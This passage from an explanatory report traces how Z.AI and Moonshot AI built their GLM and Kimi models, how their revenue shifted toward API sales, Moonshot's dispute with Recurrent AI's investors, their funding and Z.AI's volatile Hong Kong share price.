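Some failures had more ordinary causes. One trial in April ran for a week before the team found that different groups of chips were reading the data in different orders, so the software was checking predictions for one text against the answers for another. Even the final run had three late spikes and many hardware failures. After 20,000 steps, the researchers found a mistake in part of the training data, corrected it and carried on.

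The team chose 130 billion parameters so that the model would fit on one server with eight 40-gigabyte chips. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 260 gigabytes. The team also made a compressed version with half a byte per parameter, or 65 gigabytes, that could run on four gaming cards. GLM-130B beat GPT-3 by 5 percentage points on a test of predicting the last word of a passage and by 0.9 points on a broad exam of general knowledge. This was impressive for a university project, but the version of GPT-3 in the comparison was two years old.

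Tang led the project, but two students who had interned at Z.AI, Aohan Zeng and Xiao Liu, ran the training. 华商韬略 gives a more heroic account, in which Tang staked the company's survival on the model at an internal meeting, then rented 1,000 A100 chips in 2021 and trained it for eight months at a cost of 6 million yuan. The researchers' own account, written the same year as the training, is more reliable on the hardware and dates. The eight months may cover the whole project, from the first meeting to the end of training. The cost also looks low, because 6 million yuan spread over 768 chips for 58 days is less than 6 yuan per chip per hour, with nothing left for the failed trials.

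### From chatbots to coding

GLM-130B could continue text but had little training in conversation. In 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT made chatbots popular, Z.AI released ChatGLM, a version for dialogue. GLM-4 followed in January 2024 as a competitor to GPT-4. Later that year the company released AutoGLM, an agent that operates a smartphone.

| Release | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-10B | 2021 | First model with 10 billion parameters |
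| GLM-130B | August 2022 | Open weights, Chinese and English |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | Conversation |
| GLM-4 | January 2024 | Competitor to GPT-4 |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | Open weights, coding and agents |
| GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | Better coding |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | Several coding tools build it in |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | New flagship |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | Update |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Long tasks, million-token context |
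| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | New flagship, stronger in cybersecurity |
| GLM-5.4 | November 2026 | Runs some of its layers twice |

Most of the company's revenue came from installing models on customers' own computers. Banks, schools and government bodies liked this because their data never left the building. Zhang has said that government customers made up less than 20% of the total. Selling to the public was less promising. *智谱对标Anthropic还不够* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), notes that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had more than 200 million daily users by mid-2026 but earned less than a million yuan a day, mostly from shopping commissions. According to 华商韬略, Zhang said the consumer products were there to show business customers what the models could do.

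After DeepSeek's breakthrough, Tang concluded that the contest over chatbots was largely finished and that the next one would be over models that carry out tasks. Code was the natural place to start, since a model that can find a bug, fix it and test the result is already a useful agent. According to 华商韬略, the team argued about this for many nights before Tang decided to put all its effort into coding.

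Z.AI also declared 2025 its "open-source year" and published the weights of GLM-4.5 and other leading models. The license lets anyone use, modify and sell the models. This was largely a return to an old practice, since Z.AI had released GLM-130B's weights three years earlier.

### GLM-5 and after

The GLM-5 launch in February 2026 went well technically, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent added the model to their services within 24 hours. But existing subscribers complained of unclear rules, a slow rollout and a confusing upgrade, and the company lost about HK$70 billion of its market value in a day. Tang responded with a letter and a compensation plan. A chip shortage may have slowed the rollout, since demand for Z.AI's computing power had outgrown supply that month.

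GLM-5.2 came out at a much better time. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models, three days after Fable 5's launch. By June 17, Z.AI had opened GLM-5.2 to all its coding subscribers and published the weights. It announced that frontier intelligence "should not belong only to a few," as quoted in 雷达财经's *市值万亿却仍未盈利，智谱股价“离谱”吗？* (2026), a Chinese financial report. With Fable 5 gone, GLM-5.2 was for a while the highest-ranked model on Code Arena that people could use.

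The brokerage Guolian Minsheng Securities expected developers and companies to switch to GLM-5.2. Some surely did, but nobody has published sales figures that isolate the effect, and there are reasons to think it was limited. Demand was already growing fast. In the first quarter, usage was up 400% on the year before, even though Z.AI's API prices were 83% higher than at the end of 2025. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, explained the release as an attempt to attract users put off by rising American prices, and noted that a GLM subscription cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans. Z.AI was also too short of computing power to serve many new customers quickly. The interruption was brief, with Anthropic's models returning on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI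 Model Licensing System* (2026).

Anthropic had officially stopped serving mainland China in 2024 and most Chinese-owned groups abroad in 2025, but many programmers had found ways around the ban. Anthropic closed their accounts in several waves during 2026, which 虎嗅网 says pushed more of them to GLM. On July 8 China's industry ministry warned of security risks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. These longer-lasting barriers probably brought Z.AI more Chinese customers than the June order did.

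Z.AI released GLM-5.3 on August 14 and GLM-5.4 on November 23. GLM-5.4 passes each token through 28 of its layers twice, which adds computation without adding parameters. Z.AI said this made the 750-billion-parameter model comparable to models three or four times its size, but Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, noted that the announcement contained no benchmark scores for it. A larger flagship with about 3 trillion parameters is due in December, according to brokers' research summarized in 中财网's *智谱GLM-5.4 Loop架构突破 参数不增性能跃升* (2026).

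On the morning of December 4, Z.AI's shares rose more than 12%, according to 证券时报's *港股智谱涨超12%*, which gave no reason. They were soon up 20%. The likeliest trigger was the release of the M4 model the day before by MiniMax, another Chinese model developer listed in Hong Kong. MiniMax's shares were up 48% when Z.AI's were up 20%, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026), and the two stocks had risen and fallen together several times in late November. Hopes for the December flagship may also have helped.

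The company still called itself Knowledge Atlas Technology in English in a filing of July 9, but its monthly share return of December 4, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), used the name "Z.AI Co., Ltd." The Journal treated Knowledge Atlas as a former name in August, and may have been right. The company's Chinese name is still Zhipu.

### Why the money moved to the API

Z.AI's sources of income changed slowly for three years and then all at once.

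| Period | Installed systems | Cloud services, mainly the API |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 95.5% | 4.5% |
| 2023 | 90.4% | 9.6% |
| 2024 | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| 2025 | 73.7% | 26.3% |
| First half of 2026 | 14% | 86% |

The last row comes from Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss*. Income from installed systems, the old business, fell by only about a fifth from the first half of 2025, to roughly 130 million yuan. The row makes this look like a collapse because API income grew more than 27-fold over the same period, to 825 million yuan.

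Selling installed systems is a slow way to grow because each customer has different machines and needs, so Z.AI's engineers have to redo much of the work for every sale. Many contracts were one-off purchases, and the average wait for payment had grown from 21 days to 112, according to 华商韬略. The gross margin on installed general-purpose models, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell from 69.6% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 as the installations became more varied.

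The API's great advantage is how fast it can grow, because one model serves everyone and coding agents are heavy users. Z.AI's token traffic in August was more than 40 times its level at the end of 2025. The average API price more than doubled, while the company said its cost per token had fallen 80% since the start of the year. Even so, the API's gross margin was only 25%, well below what installed systems had earned.

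Some of these customers first try GLM for free, because its weights are open, then build it into their work and pay Z.AI to run it. In 2025 the company added the GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers, which helped it reach more than 242,000 paying developers. It announced in November 2026 that its platform had passed 10 million developers, but that figure includes people who pay nothing.

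### "China's Anthropic"

Z.AI used to present itself as China's OpenAI but now prefers to be seen as China's Anthropic, a comparison Chinese commentators have taken up. Both companies are best known for models that write code, and both earn most of their money from businesses and developers. On an earnings call in March 2026, Zhang said that Z.AI and Anthropic were following the same commercial path: both treat the API as their main product and rely on having the most capable model to fend off competitors.

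Many users see GLM simply as a cheaper Claude. In July a typical mix of a million tokens cost $0.90 with GLM-5.2 and $7.70 with Claude Fable 5, according to figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis cited by 虎嗅网. 虎嗅网 concluded in the same article that Z.AI and Anthropic were still far apart in technology and sales. Z.AI's annual recurring revenue reached $1 billion in July, when, according to the Journal, Anthropic's annual revenue was $65 billion.

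The clearest difference in strategy is that Anthropic keeps its weights private, though Z.AI also withheld the weights of GLM-5.4, at least at first. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.4* that he needed a Coding Plan subscription to use the model at launch, and quoted Z.AI's promise to publish the weights once it had finished "necessary safety hardening."

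## How did Yang build Moonshot AI?

Moonshot was Yang's second company. Two of its founders came from his first, Recurrent AI, whose investors have been in dispute with them since 2024. But the Journal's profile doesn't mention Recurrent.

### Recurrent AI

Yang and Zhang Yutao founded Recurrent in 2016, while Yang was still a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon. Chen Qicong, another Carnegie Mellon graduate, was also a co-founder and later became chief executive. The company sold AI software to businesses and raised nearly $100 million, according to Caixin Global. In those years, companies selling business AI had to fit their software to each customer's data, much like the slow work that held back Z.AI's installed systems.

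Apple tried to hire Yang after his doctorate. The main source for this is his adviser, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who had also worked for Apple. In The Wire China's *Who Is Moonshot AI* (2025), Salakhutdinov recalled Yang saying, "If I don't do a start up, I will always regret it." Yang had already co-founded one three years earlier, so he may have meant working on it full-time. Apple did not respond when the article's reporter asked about the attempt to hire him. *Moonshot AI's Zhilin Yang had job offer from Apple, former professor says* (Combs, 2026) reported that Salakhutdinov told the story again after K3's launch.

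After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Yang concluded that large models finally had everything they needed: enough good text on the internet, enough computing power and effective ways to train Transformers. He and Zhang left Recurrent in early 2023 to start Moonshot, and Recurrent received a stake in the new company.

### The dispute with Recurrent's investors

Founders normally promise investors that they will work full-time for the company, so Yang and Zhang needed waivers before starting another. In November 2024, five of Recurrent's seven investors filed for arbitration in Hong Kong. They alleged that Yang and Zhang had launched Moonshot and raised money without those waivers, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI $3 billion valuation overshadowed by legal dispute* (2024). Yang and Zhang's lawyers replied that the case had no basis in law or fact, according to Pandaily's *Moonshot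 AI Responds to Founder Yang Zhilin Being Taken to Arbitration*.

Zhu Xiaohu, managing partner of GSR Ventures, one of the five, wrote on social media that Moonshot began as a project inside Recurrent and spent more than two years there (Sun, 2024, *GSR Ventures Partner Responds to Arbitration Over Moonshot AI Spin-Off*). Recurrent worked on Huawei's large language model, Pangu, in 2021, so the claim isn't absurd. But the founders could have learned from that work without taking a product with them.

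Yang answered in December 2024. According to 新立场NewPosition's *Kimi估值500亿美元，杨植麟的旧账追到了上市门口* (2026), a Chinese commentary, he said that he and Chen had agreed on the separation in February 2023 and that Recurrent got its Moonshot shares for free. He had also given up half his own Recurrent stake for nothing, and helped Recurrent sell some of its Moonshot shares when the failure of Silicon Valley Bank left it short of cash. He said Recurrent's board had approved all this and that the agreements covered the waivers. The investors dispute whether the board's approval was valid and whether it was enough without the investors' own approval.

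The angriest part of the quarrel is about Zhang Yutong, who invested in Recurrent in 2016 while working at GSR, sat on its board until 2022 and is now Moonshot's president. Zhu says she received about 14% of Moonshot's original shares, more than the 9.5% that went to Recurrent, without properly telling GSR's partners or Recurrent's shareholders. Yang did not deny the grant. He said she earned the shares over several years as a co-founder, through her work on strategy and fundraising. His explanation for the grant is reasonable, but it doesn't address the complaint about disclosure.

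Someone close to Moonshot told Beijing Business Today that the investors had no faith in the company at first but now wanted its shares. Zhu said he mainly wanted a public apology from Zhang Yutong and didn't care about the shares.

The two sides had not reached a settlement, although MoneyWeek's *Yang Zhilin* says they had. Yang offered some shares in early 2025, but the investors thought the offer was too small, according to TechNode's *Moonshot arbitration case advances amid ongoing disputes* (2025). He and Zhang Yutao were still negotiating in October 2026, according to a Reuters story republished by AsiaOne as *Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder* (2026).

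Recurrent's lawyers expanded the accusations in a letter to Moonshot's investors dated March 11, 2026. They alleged that someone had moved a server with important language-model data to a Moonshot subsidiary without permission in April 2023, and that someone had deleted important data on Zhang Yutao's instructions in September 2024. DoNews reported in *估值升至500亿美元，月之暗面为赴港上市“排雷”* that the letter gave no evidence for the server claim. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Moonshot declined to comment.

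Recurrent and its investors want compensation equal to 10.5% of Moonshot's original shares. People familiar with the matter told Reuters this could be worth over $700 million at the June 2026 valuation of about $30 billion. Since 10.5% of $30 billion would be $3.15 billion, the estimate presumably allows for the new shares Moonshot has issued since. Yang is in an awkward position because he and Zhang are still directors of Recurrent's holding company, according to 金融界's *消息称月之暗面CEO杨植麟等高管正谈判 拟在IPO前和解股东纠纷* (2026). Yang and Zhang want to settle before Moonshot lists in Hong Kong, which it hopes to do in early 2027.

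### The founders

Moonshot's chief technology officer, Zhang Yutao, is the founder with the closest ties to Tang. He earned his doctorate under Tang and was a core developer of AMiner, according to Tech Buzz China's *ZHANG Yutao (张宇韬)* (2026). Zhou Xinyu, the guitarist in Yang's student band, leads work on algorithms. At Megvii, a Chinese computer-vision company, he helped design ShuffleNet, a neural network small enough for phones. Wu Yuxin, who also studied at Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon, works on Moonshot's training systems. At Meta, he helped create Detectron2, widely used software for finding objects in images.

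Published accounts give Moonshot three, four or five founders. The fifth is probably Zhang Yutong, whom Yang calls a co-founder.

NetEase's *谁在训练 Kimi K3* (2026), an article about the K3 team, exaggerates when it credits Zhang Yutao's work on AMiner with laying the foundation for Kimi's ability to read long texts. AMiner matched names and merged records, whereas reading long texts depends on memory and attention, which Yang had worked on at Carnegie Mellon.

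The company's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon," after the Pink Floyd album, and Kimi is Yang's English name. International Intrigue's *Did China just close the AI gap?* says the founders launched Moonshot on the album's 50th anniversary, which would be March 1, 2023. The Chinese text of Caixin's profile dates the company to April. The anniversary story looks like a legend, though the founders may have picked the day for some private milestone, since Yang had agreed on the separation from Recurrent in February.

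### The bet on long texts

Moonshot launched Kimi in October 2023. The chatbot could take in 200,000 Chinese characters at once, and five months later Moonshot raised the limit to two million. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had a limit of 128,000 tokens. Users could ask Kimi questions about a whole book, a company's annual report or a stack of research papers. Lawyers, financial analysts and students had obvious uses for this.

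Yang wanted long context for more than reading reports. "Lossless long context is everything," he said in one of the *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin*. He argued that a model's context window works as its memory. If the window could hold everything a user had ever discussed with the model, the model could adapt to that person, and developers would no longer need fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a particular task or customer.

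Long texts are hard to process because attention takes about a hundred times as much computation for a text ten times as long. *Moonshot Kimi*, a page on a personal website, says Moonshot handled them with several shortcuts, including compressing the text and retrieving only the relevant passages. If that's right, the context was not strictly lossless, but the page is a weak source for how Moonshot's systems worked.

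Users liked Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot. Chinese stock traders treated it as an investment theme in the spring of 2024, and in November Moonshot claimed 36 million monthly users. Investors put more than $1.3 billion into the company that year.

### The setback of 2025

The popularity did not bring in much money. An investor familiar with the accounts told the Financial Times that Moonshot's 2024 revenue was $2.4 million, according to Acento's *Yang Zhilin, aficionado del rock que fundó la empresa china Moonshot AI*, a Spanish version of the newspaper's profile. That is about seven cents for each of the 36 million users. The company was also paying for training, researchers and advertising. Moonshot did not publish its results, so outsiders don't know how much it spent on advertising.

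Kimi kept breaking down, and chatbots from larger companies soon overtook it. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a powerful reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. DeepSeek's success made it hard to defend spending on ads for a weaker model. Worried investors called Yang, and one asked why he had failed to see DeepSeek coming, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. Yang was also dealing with the arbitration and with reports, which Moonshot denied, that he and a co-founder had sold some of their shares in the company during an early funding round.

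It is unclear how many users Kimi lost. Tony Peng, who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI, told The Wire China that the company lost momentum after January. The tracking site aicpb estimated that Kimi's app and website had 50 million users in August 2025, more than Moonshot had claimed before the trouble began. But an outside estimate may not be comparable with the company's own figure. Kimi could also easily have lost users in the spring and regained them by August, when Moonshot had released a much better model.

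Two other Chinese startups, Baichuan and 01.ai, had already given up the race to train leading models and turned to applications. Yang instead put Moonshot's resources into training. He decided that the company had tried to make money too early, so he cut its advertising and stopped pushing the chatbot. He also promised to release the weights of its best models. According to 网易, when an employee proposed radical changes at a meeting early in the year, Yang went further and dropped the K1 model to move straight to K2.

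### K2

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and designed it for coding and agentic work rather than conversation. ChinaTalk's *Kimi K2 the open source way* called it the best open model available "by a clear margin." Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI researcher, liked that it would argue with users instead of flattering them.

Moonshot's engineers said that K2 relied heavily on the model from DeepSeek, the company that had caused the crisis. Yang therefore changed course partly by following DeepSeek, both in design and in giving the weights away. Using a design that DeepSeek had already published saved Moonshot, which had little revenue, the cost of finding out which design worked.

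Moonshot followed K2 with K2.5 and K2.6. Each in turn became the top open-weight model on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. American companies began to use them. The coding startup Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and DoorDash used K2.6 for some of its simpler work. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, an American AI laboratory, used K2.5 to generate some early training data for its own model.

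Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million by the start of March 2026 and $200 million in April, according to The Standard's *China AI startup Moonshot AI hits US$20 bln valuation*, which attributed the growth to more subscribers and heavier use of the API. Moonshot also launched Kimi Work, an agent for office tasks. A critic writing on Futunn that spring thought the company was taking on too much by improving its models and competing for office users at the same time. Moonshot's shortage of computing power that summer lent some support to this criticism.

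### The launch of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and can take in a million tokens of text at once. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world at launch and fourth by July 21. Within hours of the announcement, Elon Musk replied "Impressive" to a post about the results. Musk later mentioned a two-trillion-parameter model that his company was training, and Moonshot welcomed him to the "2 trillion+" club on the Chinese social network Weibo.

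Technology shares fell on Friday. Fortune (2026) reported these losses:

| Company or index | Fall on July 17 |
|---|---|
| Z.AI | almost 30% |
| SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI | 9% |
| TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips | 7% |
| Meta | over 2.4% |
| Nvidia | 1.2% |
| Nasdaq 100 | 1% |

The American figures are from early afternoon trading. Z.AI closed down 28.49%, its largest one-day fall since listing, and lost about HK$200 billion in market value. Yang's launch hurt his old teacher's company far more than any of the American companies, which makes sense because Z.AI sells the same kind of product as Moonshot and its GLM-5.2 had been the leading open-weight model until then.

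K3 can't explain all the other losses. A selloff in chip shares was already under way, and TSMC fell despite reporting a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit. K3 was also poor evidence that good models may need fewer chips than people thought, which is the usual argument for selling chip shares on such news. It was one of the largest models ever released, and Moonshot ran short of computing power three days after the launch.

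On the evening of July 19, Moonshot stopped selling new consumer subscriptions and said it would reserve its existing capacity for current subscribers while it added more capacity. "The more capable AI becomes, the greater its appetite for computing power," commented a user from Shandong quoted in *Why China’s internet is obsessed with Moonshot’s viral new Kimi model* (2026).

K3 was not especially cheap, although many people compared its launch with DeepSeek's in January 2025. It cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. 许 (2026) pointed out in *最像DeepSeek的Kimi K3，没有复制关键一击* that a typical test task cost $0.94 with K3 and about $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

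Newspapers called K3 an open-weight model from the first day, but on July 22 Moonshot still hadn't published the license or the full technical report. The staff celebrated at a Beijing nightclub on July 24, in front of a screen with slogans such as "To the Moon!", according to The Wire China's *The Moonshot Moment* (2026). Moonshot released the weights on July 27, eleven days after the launch. Investors had sold based on early test results and the company's own description, before anyone outside could download the model.

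By August, annual recurring revenue had passed $1 billion, more than three times the June figure. In October Moonshot released an upgrade, K3.1 Pro, with better coding, financial research and 3D design. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot published the weights on November 4. On December 3, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, according to Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026). In mid-November the company was also completing a legal reorganization for a possible Hong Kong listing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Sacra's *Moonshot AI*.

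### How the company is run

Moonshot has a little over 300 employees, with an average age under 30. It has no job grades or formal performance targets, and each founder deals directly with 40 to 50 people, according to 网易. At least 50 employees have founded or worked at other startups. The K3 technical report lists 401 contributors, more than the reported staff, so the list probably includes interns, outside collaborators or people who have left.

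The most detailed account of how the company makes decisions is by Wei Bing of the Chinese business publication LatePost. Zhou (2026) translated it in *The Thirty-Something Coup*. In March 2026, four months before K3's expected release, a few young researchers wanted to change its design. Their idea, Attention Residuals, lets each layer of a model draw selectively on information from earlier layers.

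The idea came from Su Jianlin, a researcher and popular blogger who lives alone in Guangzhou and works remotely. He thought of it while reading a DeepSeek paper around the Chinese New Year, wrote a simple version and posted the results in an internal group. Two colleagues joined him to test it on larger models. Zhang Yu had come to Moonshot a year earlier, and Chen Guangyu was a 17-year-old still in high school.

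The training team calculated that the company couldn't afford the full version, which had to store information from every layer and pass it between chips. "Put bluntly, we were still poor," Su wrote later. The researchers worked out a cheaper version that would barely slow the model down. They still had to persuade Yang, because a late change could delay the release. Yang decided to wait, and the technique went into K3.

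The story shows that a junior researcher with good results could change the company's most important product, but that Yang made the final decision. A flat company depends heavily on the judgment of the person at the top, and LatePost argued that young technical leaders like Yang need management even though they dislike it. Such stories also tend to come out after a success, and reporters are less likely to hear about the late changes that Yang turned down or that wasted a month of computing.

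Employees describe long hours, like those at Tang's laboratory. A person close to Moonshot's recruiting told LatePost that the company works only on large models and that "If we don't do it well, the company dies." According to a self-published post on Sina, Yang has said publicly more than once that he wakes up every day feeling the company is about to fail. The remark fits the mood of 2025, but the post is weak evidence that he said it, especially since he rarely gives interviews.

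Moonshot's meeting rooms are named after rock bands, including Nirvana, Radiohead and Splay. Its subscription plans have musical names such as Adagio and Allegro, and there is a white piano in the office. In 2014, Yang wrote a song for Splay called "Daydream," about taking his company public, counting the money and buying a Lamborghini. Yang himself told the story of the Murakami novel in an interview with a Tsinghua alumni association, and said he had forgotten everything about the book except the programmer.

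## Who paid for the two companies, and what are they worth?

Private investors have provided most of Moonshot's money, while Z.AI has raised most of its money by selling shares in Hong Kong. The Chinese state has invested in both, but its power to decide which companies may list, and where, matters more.

### Moonshot's investors

Moonshot's early money came from Chinese technology groups and venture funds. Alibaba led a $1 billion round in February 2024, and Tencent joined later. CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) also lists 5Y, IDG, Capital Today, ZhenFund and HSG, formerly Sequoia Capital's Chinese arm. Alibaba is an awkward backer because its own Qwen models compete with Kimi. Sacra gives these rounds:

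| Date | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Mid-2024 | $300 million | about $3.3 billion |
| December 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion |
| May 2026 | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion |
| October 2026 | unknown | about $50 billion |

The list has a gap in early 2026. The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing* put the total raised between November 2025 and May 2026 at roughly $3.9 billion, which is $1.4 billion more than the listed rounds add up to. Moonshot began talks on its third financing in six months while still closing the second, according to Bloomberg Law's *China's Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026).

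The July round probably valued Moonshot at $31.5 billion before the $3.5 billion of new money and $35 billion after it. Dina (2026), in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*, gave the lower figure, and Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Latest Fundraiser Lifts Valuation to USD35 Billion*, gave the higher one. The figure in the headline *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) is in Singapore dollars.

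The October figure is less certain. In July Moonshot was seeking investors at a $50 billion valuation, not counting the new investment. Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, reported that a recent round had valued the company at about that much, and Sacra says the round closed in October. Neither names an investor or the amount raised.

The public doesn't know how much of this money Moonshot has lost. Sacra estimates that Moonshot spent roughly $100 million on advertising in 2024. If so, it spent about $40 of its investors' money on advertising for every dollar of its reported $2.4 million in revenue that year.

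### What the state paid for

The state first supported this work by funding research, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's support for the GLM method. Government bodies later bought some of Z.AI's installed systems. State-owned companies still do business with Z.AI. On December 1, 2026, a data subsidiary of the telecom company China Unicom signed a cooperation agreement with it, according to 证券时报.

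State investors came later. In March 2025, local-government investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Z.AI. In May 2026, the Beijing AI Industry Fund and China Mobile, another state telecom company, appeared among Moonshot's new shareholders, Yicai Global (2026) reported. They joined a round led by Meituan, a food-delivery company. Moonshot was already worth $20 billion, and private investors had funded it through its bad year, so the state deserves little credit for spotting it early.

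China also has a national AI fund, whose best-known investment in a model developer is in DeepSeek. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*, described the unusual terms of DeepSeek's $7.4 billion round in June. Commercial investors such as Tencent got no voting rights and agreed not to sell for five years, while the national fund got voting rights and could sell at any time. CnTechPost and Yicai Global don't name the fund among Moonshot's investors.

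The state can also help by changing the listing rules. In June 2026, China's securities regulator proposed opening the "fifth standard" of Shanghai's STAR Market to developers of large AI models. This standard lets companies list before they make a profit. It was meant for drug developers, which also spend heavily on research for years before they have much to sell.

Z.AI had already prepared a Shanghai listing to raise 15 billion yuan, about $2.2 billion. By late June, its preparations had reached the official inspection stage, according to 财经网's *智谱冲刺万亿市值又回落* (2026). A mainland listing would make it easier for Z.AI to raise money from Chinese savers. In the article, analyst Guo Tao said the new rule would keep good companies from listing abroad, while analyst Zhang Xinyuan warned of a bubble.

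Moonshot has also considered listing in Shanghai. Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, attributed this to its need for cash and the long queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong.

### Moonshot moves onshore

State approval had a drawback for Moonshot. Like many Chinese startups, it had a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Investors bought shares in that company, which controlled the business in China. Bankers call this a red-chip structure. Where China restricts foreign ownership, the offshore company often controls the Chinese one through contracts instead of shares, an arrangement called a variable interest entity, or VIE. Foreign funds like these structures because they can invest in dollars under familiar company law.

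Jing Yang and Juro Osawa reported in *Moonshot AI and Other Chinese Firms Weigh Corporate Overhaul* that China's securities regulator had signaled it was less likely to approve listings by Chinese companies incorporated abroad. The signals followed the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI-agent startup with Chinese founders. Regulators treat a Hong Kong listing as an overseas one, so Moonshot needed their approval even to list there.

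Moonshot first asked for an exemption. In May 2026 it gave up and told shareholders by email that it would dismantle the structure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Six months later, Moonshot was still closing the Cayman company and moving investors' stakes to its main Chinese company, according to Sacra.

The immediate problems were delay and legal work. The regulator's new position may cause a larger one later by making it harder for Chinese startups to raise money abroad. Moonshot's existing dollar funds can stay invested for now through a joint venture, according to CnTechPost.

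Yang's own stake is probably worth far less than the $26 billion that his 51.8% of the domestic company implies at the October valuation. In an offshore structure, founders often own the Chinese company on paper while investors hold their claims abroad. As the move brings those claims onshore, Yang's percentage should fall.

Moonshot has applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong, Osawa reported in September in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, citing the Chinese outlet LatePost. The target was $3 billion one day and up to $5 billion the next, so neither number is firm. Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Bank of America are among the banks involved, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*. A US Treasury rule has restricted American investment in private Chinese AI companies since January 2025, so Constantin goes too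 far in arguing that Washington restricted chips but left capital alone. The rule generally exempts publicly traded shares, so a listing would make it easier for Americans to invest in Moonshot.

The listing could still be delayed beyond early 2027. Besides the dispute with Recurrent's investors, Kitson mentions reported data-security investigations involving both Moonshot and DeepSeek, but doesn't say what the authorities are looking for.

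### Z.AI's share price

Z.AI went public in January 2026 at HK$116.20 a share. It ended its first day of trading worth a little over HK$55 billion, about $7 billion. By late March it was worth roughly $40 billion, according to China Daily.

GLM-5.2 then set off a much steeper rise. The shares opened at about HK$1,410 on June 17, the day Z.AI released the model's weights, and touched HK$2,980 on June 22. They closed that day at HK$2,410, valuing the company at HK$1.07 trillion, or about $136 billion (范 and 薄, 2026, *大模型第一股”昨天市值破万亿港元，今天股价跌超14%*). In 2025, Z.AI had lost 4.7 billion yuan on revenue of 724 million.

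The next day the price fell by 14%. In July Z.AI used the high price to sell more shares for about HK$31.4 billion, more than six times the roughly HK$4.9 billion it had kept from the listing. Judging by its market value before and after the sale, it probably issued only about 20 million new shares, some 4% of the total, at around HK$1,600 each. On August 31 the shares closed at HK$1,195, about a quarter below that price, but Z.AI was still worth HK$556 billion.

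The shares were still volatile in late November. At points during trading, they were down more than 11% on November 25, up more than 12% on November 26 and up more than 20% on November 27. 第一财经's *港股AI概念股走高 智谱大涨15%* (2026) gave a price of HK$395.20 on the morning of December 8. This may not be comparable with the August price, because a share split could account for some or all of the difference.

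Tang directly owns about 26.8 million shares, according to 钛媒体's *万亿智谱，建立在2.67%流通盘上的资本幻觉*, a skeptical article from June. That's about 6% of the company, down from 7.4% before the listing. At the August 31 price, his shares were worth about HK$32 billion, or $4.1 billion. Z.AI's staff also did well, at least on paper. In mid-2025, 452 of its 883 employees owned shares.

### How a small float can lift a price

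A company's market value is its latest share price times all its shares, including those that nobody is allowed to sell. Z.AI offered 37.4 million shares in its listing, about 8.4% of the company. Eleven large investors, known as cornerstones, took 25.7 million of them and agreed to hold them for six months. 钛媒体 calculated that this left a *float* (the shares available to trade) of only 11.7 million, or 2.67% of the company.

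A million shares is about 0.2% of Z.AI but nearly 9% of the float. If funds want to buy that many and few holders want to sell, the funds have to keep raising their offers, and the last price they pay sets the value of all 446 million shares. Between the morning of June 17 and the close on June 22, the price rose by about HK$1,000, which added about HK$446 billion to Z.AI's market value. Buyers spent far less than that. Even on June 22, all trading in the shares came to about HK$9.3 billion.

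Z.AI joined the Hang Seng Tech Index on June 8, so funds that track the index had to buy its shares regardless of price. It also joined Stock Connect, which lets mainland investors buy Hong Kong shares.

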